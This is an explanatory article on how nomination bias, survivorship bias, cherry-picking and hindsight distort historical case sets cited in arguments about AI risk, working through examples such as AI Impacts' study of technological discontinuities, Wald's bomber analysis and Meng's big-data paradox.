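# Correcting nomination and survivorship bias in historical case sets used for AI risk arguments

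## Historical cases in arguments about AI risk

A case set is a collection of historical cases used as evidence for a general claim. Case sets are very common in the debate over the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) because the disputed outcomes lie in the future, and earlier technologies provide the closest thing to data. Most of these sets contain cases that people happened to remember or suggest, and people could remember only what had survived. An outcome that is common in such a set may therefore be rare in history, or vice versa. This is as much a problem for arguments that AI is dangerous as for arguments that it is not.

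Nuclear weapons are the stock example of a sudden technological leap. *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* (Grace, 2015) recounts that in 1940 nobody had made an explosive even twice as effective as TNT, and by 1945 the best one was thousands of times as effective. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI catastrophe, and others who think AI could advance very fast have used the bomb as an analogy. Railways are used to argue against alarm about AI. *Del apocalipsis ferroviario al de la Inteligencia Artificial* (Hernández, 2026), a Spanish newspaper article, likens warnings about the end of humanity from engineers who resign from AI companies to the 19th-century medical panic over the locomotive, and calls human resistance to progress a constant of history.

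Both sides can cite accurate examples without showing how typical they are. To judge how likely a sudden leap is, a reader has to compare the atomic bomb with other technologies of the same period. If most engines, medicines and weapons improved in small steps, a leap is possible but unusual. Similarly, the railway panic has to be weighed against alarms that turned out to be justified. Testing the claim that people always panic about new technology also requires counting the technologies that arrived without any panic. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) looked for fears of technological doom in the early Industrial Revolution, from about the 1770s, and found none. Benjamin Franklin was one of the few people who saw from the first hot air balloons that air power would transform war, and he hoped it might persuade rulers that war was folly.

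### Four kinds of case set

People cite collections of past jumps in technology to support the claim that AI capabilities could leap ahead with little notice. The atomic bomb is the best-known case in these collections. The research group AI Impacts built the most thorough collection, partly from cases that people suggested to it.

People mostly use collections of past warnings to argue that the present alarm about AI will come to nothing. Their usual source is Pessimists Archive, a website of old press clippings about fears of new inventions. The investor Marc Andreessen cited it in his essay "AI Will Save the World", and the AI researcher Andrew Ng wondered whether today's statements about human extinction would one day appear there. People who worry about AI keep their own lists of warnings that were ignored and later proved correct.

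A person who predicts a catastrophe commits to its happening, whereas a person who warns of one may mean only that it could happen unless somebody acts. The political scientist John Mueller collects such predictions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, Mueller (2026) compares the current talk of a 10 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade with failed prophecies, such as Hans Morgenthau's 1979 declaration that the world was moving unavoidably towards a strategic nuclear war. Sets like this one support the claim that forecasts of catastrophe deserve little trust, however eminent the forecaster.

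The last set consists of technologies that people could have built but did not. These cases bear on whether anyone could hold back from building a dangerous AI. Tallarita (2026), in *Why would anyone build it?*, argued from the making of the atomic bomb that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will very probably exist if it is feasible. A good collection of unbuilt technologies is the natural test of that argument, but it is the hardest of the four sets to assemble because such technologies leave little evidence.

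### Six terms and twenty invented technologies

To define the terms, suppose that an island's workshops introduced exactly 20 new technologies over a century, and that a historian wants to know how often a technology there improved in a sudden jump.

The *population* is every case the general claim covers, whether or not anyone has recorded it. Here it is all 20 technologies, including any the island has forgotten.

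*Coding* means assigning each case to an outcome category by a stated rule. The historian's rule is that a technology jumped if its performance at least doubled within a single year. By this rule, 4 of the 20 technologies jumped, but a different rule could give a different count. The choice of rule also matters for real cases. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the bomb as an enormous jump in explosive power per kilogram but finds no clear sign of progress in explosive power per dollar, so a researcher who coded the bomb by cost instead of weight might not count it as a jump.

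The *base rate* is the share of cases in a population that have a given outcome. For jumps on the island, it is 4 in 20. The historian is trying to find this figure.

The *sampling frame* is the list from which cases are drawn. The historian has no list of all 20 technologies, only the catalogue of the island's museum. The catalogue includes all 4 technologies that jumped, because the curators preferred dramatic exhibits, and 8 of the 16 that did not, for a total of 12.

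*Inclusion probability* is the chance that a given case in the population ends up in the case set. The historian draws 6 of the 12 catalogue entries at random, so each technology in the catalogue has an inclusion probability of one half, and each of the 8 technologies outside it has an inclusion probability of zero. On average, the draw yields 2 jumps and 4 technologies without a jump, from which the historian would estimate a rate of one in three. The draw is fair, but the catalogue introduces an error that drawing more entries from it would not remove.

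A *reference class* is the population whose base rate someone applies to a new case. Suppose a twenty-first technology appears on the island and an investor asks whether it will jump. If the historian uses all 20 earlier technologies as the reference class, the answer is one in five. But the new technology is electrical, and 2 of the 5 earlier electrical technologies jumped, so using only those gives two in five. Both counts are correct, so counting more carefully can't settle which to use. The historian has to judge which earlier technologies the new one resembles in the ways that matter.

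Arguments about AI leave most of these steps unstated. Someone who says that new technologies usually frighten people for no reason has chosen a population and a rule for what counts as "no reason", and has drawn cases from some sampling frame, very often memory. Asking about each of the six steps in turn is a reasonable way to analyze such an argument.

### What a case can show

How much a biased case set matters depends on the claim it is used to support. A historical case can support a claim that something is possible, a claim about how it comes about, or a claim about how often it happens.

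Claims about what is possible need the least evidence. A single sound case is enough to show that a measure of technological performance can leap by a huge factor within five years, which refutes the view that technology only ever improves gradually. It doesn't matter that the bomb is famous, or that the person who brought it up was looking for a frightening example. The case would fail if the event did not happen as described or if the leap disappeared under a fairer measure. Mueller's list similarly shows that distinguished people can be confidently wrong about approaching catastrophe, and no further cases could change that.

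Claims about mechanism depend on detail, so a few well-documented cases may be worth more for them than a large random sample of obscure ones. The difficulty is identifying the right mechanism. Grace points out that the nuclear analogy for AI is about a single nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive, and not about the leap in the power of explosives. AI Impacts attributes that leap mainly to the huge gap between the energy in chemical reactions and the energy in nuclear ones, though people often attribute it to the chain reaction and its threshold. The fact that explosives once improved very fast does not show that AI shares either mechanism, so anyone who reasons from the bomb to AI has to specify which one they mean. An AI system that improves itself faster and faster past some threshold would resemble the pile, while a new method that draws on a far richer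 source of capability would be more like the step from chemical to nuclear energy.

The choice of cases is decisive for claims about frequency. "Usually", "rarely", "every time" and "a constant of history" all describe a share of some population, and cases picked for their interest cannot give that share. The headline of Schlott (2026), a commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, begins *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary* and goes on to claim that, according to history, technology makes lives better, not worse. A few inventions that improved life show that technology can do so, but the general claim needs a representative set, in which outcomes occur in roughly the same proportions as in the population. For the same reason, Mueller's prophecies cannot show how often predictions of disaster fail. Some people in the 1920s and 1930s correctly predicted another great European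 war, and the failure rate depends on how many correct predictions like theirs there were.

People arguing about AI risk often move from one kind of claim to another without saying so. Tallarita read Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project to learn why physicists kept working on a weapon they thought could wipe out humanity, and found their reasons eerily similar to those AI developers give today. One well-told case can support that claim about mechanism. But the conclusion that superintelligence is extremely likely to exist if it is feasible depends on how often such reasons lead people to go through with a project, which a history of a project that people did go through with cannot establish. The reasons may be so powerful that people nearly always go ahead, but that is also a claim about frequency, and checking it requires looking for cases in which people had similar reasons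 and stopped.

### Nomination bias and survivorship bias

Cases go missing from a set in two main ways, and the remedies differ.

*Nomination bias* is the distortion that arises when cases enter a set because someone remembers or suggests them, which is more likely for some outcomes than for others. In a small example from the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site, a commenter replied to a post under the heading "please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech panic". The commenter proposed the early-2000s worry about "grey goo", a swarm of tiny self-copying machines that would consume everything in its path, as the false panic most similar to today's fears about AI. It may well belong in the dataset, but it was nominated because one reader remembered it, already regarded it as false and saw a likeness to AI. A duller worry from the same years, such as one that a few engineers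 raised in a trade journal and then dealt with, is much less likely to be nominated. Pessimists Archive also invites readers to send in clippings, and readers can infer what to send from its stated aim of curing fear of the new by looking back at fear of the old.

The duller worry is still in the trade journal, though, and a researcher who read the whole journal would find it. In principle, then, researchers can correct nomination bias by searching in a way that does not depend on anyone's memory. *Survivorship bias* arises because cases with some outcomes leave fewer records, or none. Searching cannot recover records that do not exist, so researchers have to infer the missing cases from the ones that remain.

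The standard illustration of survivorship bias comes from the Second World War. In the popular version, the American military counts the bullet holes in bombers returning from combat, finds most of them in the fuselage and few around the engines, and plans to armour the fuselage. Abraham Wald, a mathematician in the Statistical Research Group at Columbia University, objects that the planes hit around the engines did not come back, so the armour should go there.

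Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for this scene. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and contain no advice about armour. The best support is a later recollection by W. Allen Wallis, a colleague in the group, that the military was inclined to protect the parts where returning planes had the most hits. By this account, Wald assumed on good evidence that hits in combat fell evenly over the whole aircraft, so a shortage of hits on one part of the returning planes indicated that hits there were deadly. The memoranda were nearly lost. Wallis had kept a box of the group's loose papers, and around 1980 he gave it to Phil DePoy of the Center for Naval Analyses, who judged that only the items by Wald were worth saving.

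The method in Wald's memoranda is more useful than the legend about them. In one numerical example from *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), 400 planes set out on a mission. 320 return untouched, 60 return with one to five hits, and 20 do not return, so nobody can count the hits they took. An observer who studied only the 60 damaged planes would have to conclude that planes always survive being hit. Wald instead assumed that enemy fire had brought down all 20 and that every hit was equally dangerous. Together with the data, these assumptions imply that a plane has about an 85 percent chance of surviving any given hit, and that about 12 of the 20 lost planes went down at the first hit. In the next memorandum, Wald replaced the assumption of equal danger with a weaker one, that later hits are at least as dangerous as earlier ones, and calculated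 upper limits on the chance that a given number of hits would bring a plane down.

Wald's analysis of bullet holes depended on knowing that 400 planes had taken off, which told him how many were missing. Someone who collects old warnings or abandoned technologies rarely has that figure, and has to estimate how many cases there were to begin with before asking what became of them.

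## How memorable cases distort a base rate

The size of nomination bias depends on the ratio r, which is the probability that a case with the outcome is included in the set, divided by the probability that a case without the outcome is included. Nomination bias occurs when people's memories or suggestions move r away from 1. The outcome is more common in the set than in the population when r is above 1, and less common when r is below 1.

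Suppose that 1,000 new technologies appeared over some period and that 50 of them, or 5 percent, improved in a sudden jump. A researcher asks people for examples, and they are ten times as likely to nominate any given jump as any given technology that improved steadily. If each steady technology has a chance q of getting into the set, each jump has a chance of 10q. On average the set will contain 500q jumps (50 × 10q) and 950q steady technologies, so jumps will make up 500 of every 1,450 cases, or about 34 percent. For any base rate p, the same steps give:

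share in the set = pr / (pr + 1 − p)

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, because nomination multiplies the odds of the outcome by r. Here r is 10, so the odds of a jump rise from 50:950 in the population to 500:950 in the set. The museum catalogue on the imaginary island listed every jump and half of the other technologies, so r was 2 and the odds rose from 4:16 to 4:8.

The jumps don't all have to be equally memorable. The atomic bomb is much more likely to come up than a jump in some obscure industrial process, but the formula still holds if r compares jumps' average chance of coming up with the average chance for everything else.

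| Base rate in the population | Share in the set if r = 3 | If r = 10 | If r = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 9% | 23% |
| 5% | 14% | 34% | 61% |
| 20% | 43% | 71% | 88% |
| 50% | 75% | 91% | 97% |

When an outcome is rare and people are r times as likely to nominate cases with that outcome as other cases, its share of the set is almost r times its base rate. The proportional distortion is largest for rare outcomes. This weakens arguments that use nominated cases to show that sudden leaps are fairly common. It also weakens arguments from false alarms. If only a fifth of past warnings were false alarms, but people were ten times as likely to nominate those as the others, 71 percent of the warnings in the set would be false alarms.

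### How large the ratio might be

In *Availability* (1973), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily they can think of examples. This usually works because common things are easier to recall, but ease of recall also depends on things unrelated to frequency, such as how famous an example is.

In one of their experiments, people listened to a recording of 39 names, one every two seconds. On some lists, 19 of the names belonged to very famous women and 20 to less famous men, and on the others the sexes were reversed. One group then wrote down all the names they could remember, and on average they recalled 12.3 of the 19 very famous names but only 8.4 of the other 20. A second group judged whether the list had contained more men or more women, and 80 of the 99 people wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. In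 terms of the formula, people in the first group were about 1.5 times as likely to recall a given famous name as a given less famous one, so famous names made up 49 percent of the list but 59 percent of what they remembered.

The less famous people in Tversky and Kahneman's study were still celebrities, such as the actress Lana Turner. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances*, took their unknown names from the telephone directory instead. One of their lists had 40 famous men and 30 unknown women. Students recalled 40 percent of the famous names and 7 percent of the unknown ones, which makes r nearly 6. Famous names made up 85 percent of those they recalled, but their estimates of the share of men were only moderately wrong, averaging 64 percent when the true share was 57. In a second experiment with the same list, telling some students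 beforehand that they would have to estimate the proportions did not reliably change their estimates.

The gap between 64 and 85 percent matters a great deal for a case set built from suggestions, because people make those suggestions from memory. People estimating how often technologies jump can make some allowance for the dull ones they have forgotten, but they can't offer a forgotten technology as an example.

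Research on a better-known experiment supports the same conclusion. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people (69 percent) chose first place for most of them, presumably because it is easier to think of words by their first letter. *Many Labs 3* (Ebersole et al., 2016) repeated the experiment with 3,088 people, and 1,612 (52 percent) chose first place for most of the letters. The effect size, in standard deviations, fell from 0.82 to 0.09. It was larger, at 0.50, when participants estimated how much more often a letter came first instead of choosing a position. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of repeated experiments, lists the replication as successful and reports only the 0.50 effect.

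The choice of letters is also a problem. Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, relay a criticism by Lopes and Oden that 12 of the 20 English consonants are more common in first place. Tversky and Kahneman had tested only exceptions, so a person who knew how consonants generally behave would have got them wrong. The 1998 study tested German speakers on a wider range of letters, comparing first place with second. People's judgments broadly followed the true proportions, but the words they produced did not. For every letter tested, the typical participant produced at least as many words with it in first place as in second, even though C, for instance, comes first only about 10 percent of the time in German. People may therefore judge frequencies fairly well while producing very unrepresentative examples.

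News coverage can skew a set of examples before memory does. In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) reanalysed a 1978 study by Lichtenstein and colleagues. In that study, homicide was 23 percent less common than suicide in the United States, but a newspaper reported it 9.6 times as often, so a given homicide was about 12 times as likely to be reported as a given suicide. Pachur found that the press over-reports dramatic causes of death in all three of the data sets that measured coverage, but that people's own estimates of the death rates do not reliably show the same distortion. The estimates followed what people had seen among their friends and relatives much more closely than what they had seen in the media.

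That is reassuring about people's estimates of common dangers, but less so about historical case sets, because people can't draw on their friends' experience of events like the introduction of the steam engine. People who nominate historical cases probably rely on books, articles and documentaries, which over-represent dramatic cases. None of these experiments measured r for historical technologies, and a value of 10 is only an assumption. But the name experiments give ratios of 1.5 and nearly 6, and the newspaper gives 12, so 10 is not an unreasonably high guess.

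### Why more nominations do not help

Asking more people for suggestions usually won't fix an unrepresentative case set. The chance q determines the size of the set but cancels out of the formula. If r stays the same, doubling the number of nominations doubles both the jumps and the steady technologies, so their proportions don't change.

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng worked out what this kind of error costs. The work began when an agency asked whether it should put more trust in a survey of 5 percent of a population or in administrative records covering 80 percent of it. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, answered with an identity for the difference between the average in a sample and the average in the population:

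error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population in the sample, and σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, which is √(p(1 − p)) for a yes-or-no outcome. ρ, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, is the correlation across the whole population between being in the sample and having the outcome. The identity is algebraic, so it holds exactly for any sample, however the researcher obtained it.

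Suppose the researcher stops after collecting 40 of the 1,000 technologies. On average, about 13.8 of the 40, or 34.5 percent, will be jumps. The share among all 1,000 is 5 percent, so the error is 0.295. The fraction sampled is 0.04, so the square-root term is √24, or 4.90, and σ is √(0.05 × 0.95), or 0.218. Dividing 0.295 by the product of 4.90 and 0.218 gives a correlation of about 0.28. A random sample of 40 would typically give a correlation of about 0.03, positive or negative. The maximum possible correlation is 0.89, which would occur if all 40 cases were jumps.

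Meng converts such errors into an effective sample size, which is the size of the random sample that would have the same mean squared error. Someone who draws one technology at random and takes it as typical would estimate the rate of jumps at 0 percent if that technology improved steadily and 100 percent if it jumped. That estimate is off by 5 points 95 percent of the time and by 95 points the rest of the time, for a mean squared error of 0.0475. The squared error of the nominated set is 0.295², or 0.087. Dividing 0.0475 by 0.087 gives an effective sample size of about 0.55. The share of jumps among the 40 nominated cases is therefore a worse estimate of how often technologies jump than a guess from one random case.

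This result applies only to using the raw share in the set as an estimate of the base rate. The 40 cases may still be excellent evidence that jumps are possible and of how they happen, and a researcher who knew r could solve the formula for the base rate.

If the researcher continues to 80 cases and r is still 10, the square-root term falls to 3.39 but the correlation rises to 0.40, so the error and the effective sample size do not change. This continues until the set has 145 cases, when it contains all 50 jumps and 95 steady technologies. After that, only steady technologies are left to nominate, so the share of jumps falls to 17 percent at 290 cases and 10 percent at 500. More nominations therefore help only once the researcher is well on the way to listing every technology.

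The usual 95 percent confidence interval, calculated as if the cases were a random sample, runs from about 20 to 49 percent with 40 cases and from 27 to 42 percent with 145. Neither interval contains the true figure of 5 percent, yet the researcher would grow more confident as the interval narrowed. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

Meng's main example is a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election. The correlation between saying one would vote for Donald Trump and being in the survey data was only about −0.005. Yet with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people, 1 percent of eligible voters, would be no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. The correlation in the technology example is about 55 times as large. But the loss from a given correlation grows with the size of the population, so it depends on how many technologies there were as well as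 on how people remember them. *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) applies the same identity to a poll on the 2024 election.

Meng could calculate the correlation for 2016 because the votes had since been counted. It cannot be estimated from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample was included. Collectors of historical cases are in the position of a pollster before the election, and they may never get a full count. If 34 percent of the cases in a set are jumps, the base rate could be 1 percent with an r of 52, 5 percent with an r of 10, or 15 percent with an r of 3, and nothing in the set distinguishes between these possibilities.

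*Big data, big problems* (2021), which defends large COVID-19 surveys against critics who had used Meng's framework, objects to treating the framework as a general measure of quality because it covers only errors in who gets into the sample. In a historical set, it would miss coding errors, such as counting a technology as a jump because someone misread an old performance figure. The paper also notes that the correlation can rise without any change in how people enter the sample, as it did in the step from 40 cases to 80.

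It also argues that a biased survey may still be good for tracking trends. The odds formula suggests that this would be true of historical cases if r stayed nearly constant over time. Nomination would then multiply the odds of a jump by about the same amount in any two centuries, and a comparison between them would be sound even though both rates were wrong. But people probably remember the smaller jumps of the last few decades much better than those of the 18th century, so r has probably changed.

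### What one more example is worth

In debates, people cite a single striking example more often than a set of 40 cases. How persuasive that example should be depends on how they found it.

A reader might think it equally likely that jumps are rare, with 10 among the 1,000 technologies, or common, with 200. Someone then draws a technology at random, and it turns out to have jumped. The chance of this was 1 percent if jumps are rare and 20 percent if they are common, so by Bayes' rule the reader should now favour the second view by 20 to 1, a probability of about 95 percent. If the technology had improved steadily instead, the probability that jumps are common would have fallen slightly, from 50 to about 45 percent.

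Suppose instead that someone went looking for a jump and found one. With a 30 percent chance of noticing each jump that existed, they were practically certain to find at least one if there were 200, and had a 97 percent chance even if there were only 10. Finding one should therefore raise the reader's probability that jumps are common only from 50 percent to a little under 51. Even if the same example is equally well documented in both stories, it carries almost no weight in the second because the searcher would very probably have found one either way.

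Somebody searching old newspapers for silly predictions would find plenty whether a fifth or nine-tenths of all predictions were silly, so another foolish headline from the 1890s does little to show that most alarms are false. For the same reason, the atomic bomb does little to show that jumps are common.

A search can still be informative if the reader knows how thorough it was. With the same 30 percent chance of noticing each jump, a search would find about 3 jumps if they are rare and about 60 if they are common. Finding only 3 is therefore strong evidence that jumps are rare, even though every case on the list is a jump. Econlib's *The Bayesian Prisoner's Dilemma* makes the general point about articles that people send each other in an argument. The recipient should ask whether the evidence is stronger or weaker than expected, and weaker evidence for a claim than expected is a reason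 to believe the claim less.

### Cherry-picking, publication bias and hindsight bias

Cherry-picking can produce the same numbers as nomination bias, but it is deliberate. In *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, Yudkowsky imagined a clever arguer, hired to sell a box that may or may not contain a diamond, who says only true things but leaves out whatever is inconvenient. In *The Bottom Line*, he argued that because such an arguer chooses the conclusion before looking for reasons, the written argument is evidence only of which box's owner paid more. That goes a little too far because, as the blogger dkl9 replied in *Clever arguers give weak evidence, not zero* (2023), it is often hard to argue convincingly for something false, so a convincing argument is still some evidence. The same applies to cherry-picked cases, since an advocate with a bad thesis may run out of good examples.

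Nomination bias will skew a set of cases if the contributors all remember the same famous ones, even if they are honest and disagree with the person collecting the cases. Inviting opponents to contribute is therefore a better remedy for cherry-picking than for nomination bias. Opponents will supply examples that an advocate left out, but they are no more likely than the advocate to remember a technology that improved by 3 percent a year.

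Publication bias works earlier, by keeping some results out of print. *Registered Reports* observes that scientists have few incentives to repeat earlier experiments or to report negative results. For example, Sedlmeier and his co-authors wrote in 1998 that almost every textbook on cognitive psychology cited the letter experiment, yet they could find only one published replication, a one-page article. A collector who read every journal would avoid nomination bias in published work but would still miss results that researchers never published.

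Hindsight bias is the tendency, after learning an outcome, to think it was more predictable than it was. It distorts how people judge the cases in a set, even when the set contains every case in the population. A reader who knows that the railways did not drive passengers mad may find it hard to see how any competent doctor could have worried about it, and so may code a reasonable precaution as hysteria. Hindsight can also make nomination bias worse, because a warning that looks ridiculous in retrospect makes a better story, and people are more likely to remember it when asked for examples.

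## Sudden technology jumps collected from suggestions

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially revised in 2020) examined how often technologies make sudden jumps. The researchers wanted a starting estimate that they could adjust with evidence about AI. They acknowledge that their choice of cases skews the results, and they published enough detail for others to judge how badly.

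### From ninety suggestions to 38 trends

AI Impacts began with about ninety suggestions of technologies or trends that might have jumped. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, these came from a question on Facebook, another on Quora, private communications, a bounty on its website, and Google image searches for abrupt graphs. The researchers found more candidates during the investigation. All of these ways of collecting suggestions favour jumps; for example, a bounty for sudden progress gives people no reason to submit a technology that improved smoothly.

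Suggestions usually named a technology, so the researchers had to choose a metric to plot. For cotton gins, which remove the seeds from cotton, they could have used the amount of cotton a worker could gin in a day, the cost of producing a dollar's worth of ginned cotton, or the number of worker injuries. They preferred metrics that seemed likely to contain a jump and had data that were easy to find. They excluded metrics that nobody cares about, such as the number of live fish in Times Square, and those nearly the same as a metric they already knew had jumped.

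The researchers often started investigating a metric and then set it aside. Around fifty suggestions were still unexamined or unfinished when they described their methods. The published results cover 38 trends in 21 areas, although the summary post gives the number of trends as 37 at the start and 38 at the end.

### Measuring a jump in years

Ship size and the power of explosives have no common unit, so the researchers measured every jump in years of past progress. For each point in a trend, they decided how fast progress had been until then, nearly always treating the trend as linear (the same gain each year) or exponential (the same percentage growth each year). They then calculated how long progress at the old rate would have taken to reach the new point, and subtracted the time that had actually passed.

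In the study's example, a trend has been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 600 units five years ago. A new development takes it to 800. At the old rate, the extra 200 units would have taken 100 years, but they took 5, so the jump counts as 95 years of progress. Jumps of at least 10 years counted as substantial, and jumps of at least 100 years as large.

This measure depends heavily on how fast the trend was already moving. If the trend in the example had been rising by 20 units a year, the same 200 units would have been only 5 years ahead of schedule and would not have counted. The subtraction also excludes a technology that makes no progress for a century and then makes the whole century's expected progress at once. When a trend speeds up, the researchers generally recognise the faster rate only from the third point, so the first two points of the faster period can both count as jumps.

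Some past trends were so irregular, or had so few data points, that a new point far from the best-guess line was not very surprising. A researcher therefore used judgment to decide which jumps clearly departed from an established trend, and called those robust. This step removed most of the jumps.

| | All jumps of 10 years or more | Jumps of 100 years or more | Robust jumps of 10 years or more | Robust jumps of 100 years or more |
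|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |
| Share of trends | 53% | 39% | 42% | 32% |

### Ten events worth more than a century

Ten events account for the 14 jumps in the last column, because some events appear in more than one trend:

- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, about 2650 BC (height of structures)
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, 1858 (size of ships)
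- the first working transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858, and the second, 1866 (speed of messages)
- the Paris Gun, a German weapon of 1918 (altitude)
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 (speed of passengers and of military payloads)
- the George Washington Bridge in New York, 1931 (length of span)
- the atomic bomb, 1945 (explosive power by weight)
- the first intercontinental missile, 1957 (speed of military payloads)
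- a ceramic superconductor, 1987 (the highest temperature at which a material conducts electricity without resistance)

On average, a trend had about a 0.1 percent chance of a large robust jump in any given year, or about 2 percent over 20 years. These jumps accounted for 14 percent of the total progress in an average trend.

The study also gives a lower rate of 0.02 percent a year. The two figures come from different ways of averaging. Suppose one trend has one jump in 100 years of data and another has one jump in 4,900 years. The average of their separate rates is 0.51 percent a year, but pooling the data gives two jumps in 5,000 years, or 0.04 percent a year. Some of the study's trends go back thousands of years with very poor data, and those years lower the pooled figure. The 0.1 percent figure is probably more relevant to a modern technology, but it gives a short trend as much weight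 as a long one.

The size of a jump can depend on a narrow choice of metric. Before 1858, messages between New York and London went by ship and took more than a week. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports that the first cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours. AI Impacts measured the speed of a 140-character message, and by that metric the cable was 2,085 years ahead of the trend. But a message of more than about 1,400 words would still have arrived sooner by ship, so a trend for long documents might have shown no progress.

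The *Great Eastern* shows how much the measured size of a jump can depend on the curve fitted to the earlier trend. The ship was about six times larger by volume than any other afloat. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* compared it with the Royal Navy's largest warships because there was no long record of ship sizes in general. This was a reasonable substitute, since the world's largest ship three years earlier had been only slightly bigger than the biggest warship. If warships had been growing exponentially, the *Great Eastern* was 416 years ahead of the trend by tonnage and 407 by weight.

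But the warships' growth fits a hyperbola better. One divided by the cube of the tonnage falls in roughly a straight line and reaches zero in about 1869, which implies that ships of unlimited size should have been possible by then. On this curve, no ship launched in 1858 could be more than 11 years ahead of schedule, and the *Great Eastern* was exactly that far ahead by tonnage. None of the warships was as much as 10 years ahead.

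The hyperbola reaches infinite ship size in 1869, so the trend could not have continued for long. But it fit the past data well, which is all the study's method requires of a trend. The choice of curve determines whether the *Great Eastern* belongs among the ten events or barely counts as a jump. In *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere instead measured the ship by how long the rest of the world took to catch up. No passenger ship was longer until 1899, a gap of 41 years.

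Sempere had the same difficulty with journeys around the world. Yuri Gagarin's orbit in 1961 was 1 year ahead of the trend if progress is measured in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if it is measured in halvings of the travel time, so it passes the 10-year threshold only on the second measure.

### Whether 32 percent is an upper bound

AI Impacts says that the 32 percent figure could "at best" inform a loose upper bound on how often similar trends jump, because the researchers picked trends they expected to be jumpy. By the odds formula, jumps should therefore be less common among technological trends in general.

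This is probably the largest error in the figure. But there are several errors in the other direction, and 32 percent is a secure upper bound only if they could not outweigh this one.

The suggestions were less good at picking out jumps than the selection process implies. Many were famous inventions that showed no jump on the metrics the researchers tried. Penicillin produced no jump in deaths from syphilis, and breech-loading rifles did not fire much faster than other guns of the time. Eli Whitney's cotton gin of 1793 was 10 to 25 years ahead of the trend, but the researchers did not judge the jump robust. On the same graph, two obscure improvements from 1747 and 1788 appear to be more than a thousand years ahead, although this may only reflect missing data about earlier gins.

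The researchers also came across the *Great Eastern* while investigating something else. Grace at first took the failure of so many suggestions as a sign that jumps were rare, but revised that view when jumps kept turning up where nobody was looking for them. If people mostly nominate important technologies, and importance has little to do with whether a technology jumped, then the ratio r may not be far above 1, and the 32 percent figure may be only a little too high.

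The researchers probably missed some jumps because the data were poor. They counted a data point as a jump only if they had at least two earlier points, and they called a jump robust only if they had a good record of what came before it. The achievable delay of light pulses may have jumped by a large amount in 1994, but the data were too weak to tell. The price of books in England fell steeply after the invention of printing, but it had apparently fallen about as steeply not long before, so the researchers could not say whether printing had caused a jump. Sempere thinks these strict requirements excluded real jumps.

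The 32 percent figure also doesn't refer to a fixed time period. The study's image-recognition trend covers about two years, while its trends in the height of structures cover several thousand. At a constant rate of 0.1 percent a year, about 10 percent of trends would have a large robust jump within 100 years, and 63 percent within 1,000. So even if 32 percent were an upper bound for this mixture of periods, it would not be one for trends that all ran for a thousand years. The yearly rate is more useful for forecasting AI.

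The effect of the fifty unfinished suggestions is hard to predict. The researchers could finish only the suggestions that had enough data, and industries that keep good records may improve more steadily. If so, the unfinished suggestions would contain more jumps than the finished ones. But the researchers may equally have started with the most promising candidates, which would leave fewer jumps among the rest.

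Finally, 38 trends is a small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the 95 percent confidence interval around 12 out of 38 would run from about 19 to 47 percent. Probably still fewer than 32 percent of ordinary trends, followed for similar periods, had a large robust jump, but how many fewer depends on r, which nobody has measured for this set.

### Jumps that come in clusters

Four of the ten events come from only three trends, the speeds at which passengers, messages and military payloads crossed the Atlantic. The four events are the two telegraph cables, the 1919 flight and the 1957 missile, and the flight counts in two of the trends. Treating the events as separate evidence about technology would be a mistake, because the three trends share a feature that makes jumps likely.

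A vehicle can set a speed record for crossing the Atlantic only once it can make the whole crossing. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 had a top speed of about 30 miles per hour, roughly the average speed of the record-holding liner in 1909. Grace points out that if the aeroplane had been able to cross, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But aeroplanes could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles or so until 1919. They had been getting faster for 16 years by then, and all of those gains entered the record at once. The first non-stop flight was about four times as fast as the best liner, which put it 351 years ahead of the trend for military payloads.

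The ballistic missile is an even clearer case. It has no power for most of its flight, so it must travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest earlier aeroplane in the trend flew at 288 knots. Whenever the first such missile succeeded, it was bound to be far faster than the aeroplanes unless they had improved enormously by then. Someone watching rockets improve could have predicted this jump, though not from the transatlantic record.

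Counting areas instead of trends makes little difference to the overall share. The ten events fall in 9 of the 21 areas, or 43 percent. If the three transatlantic areas count as one, the figure is 7 of 19, or 37 percent.

Clustering has more effect on how much confidence the figures deserve. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent cases by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)c, where m is the average number of cases in a cluster and c is the correlation between cases in the same cluster. The study has 38 trends in 21 areas, so m is 1.8. If c were 0.5, the 38 trends would carry about as much information as 27 independent ones, and the confidence interval would widen to about 17 to 50 percent. This value of c is a guess, and the formula ignores connections between areas, such as those across the Atlantic.

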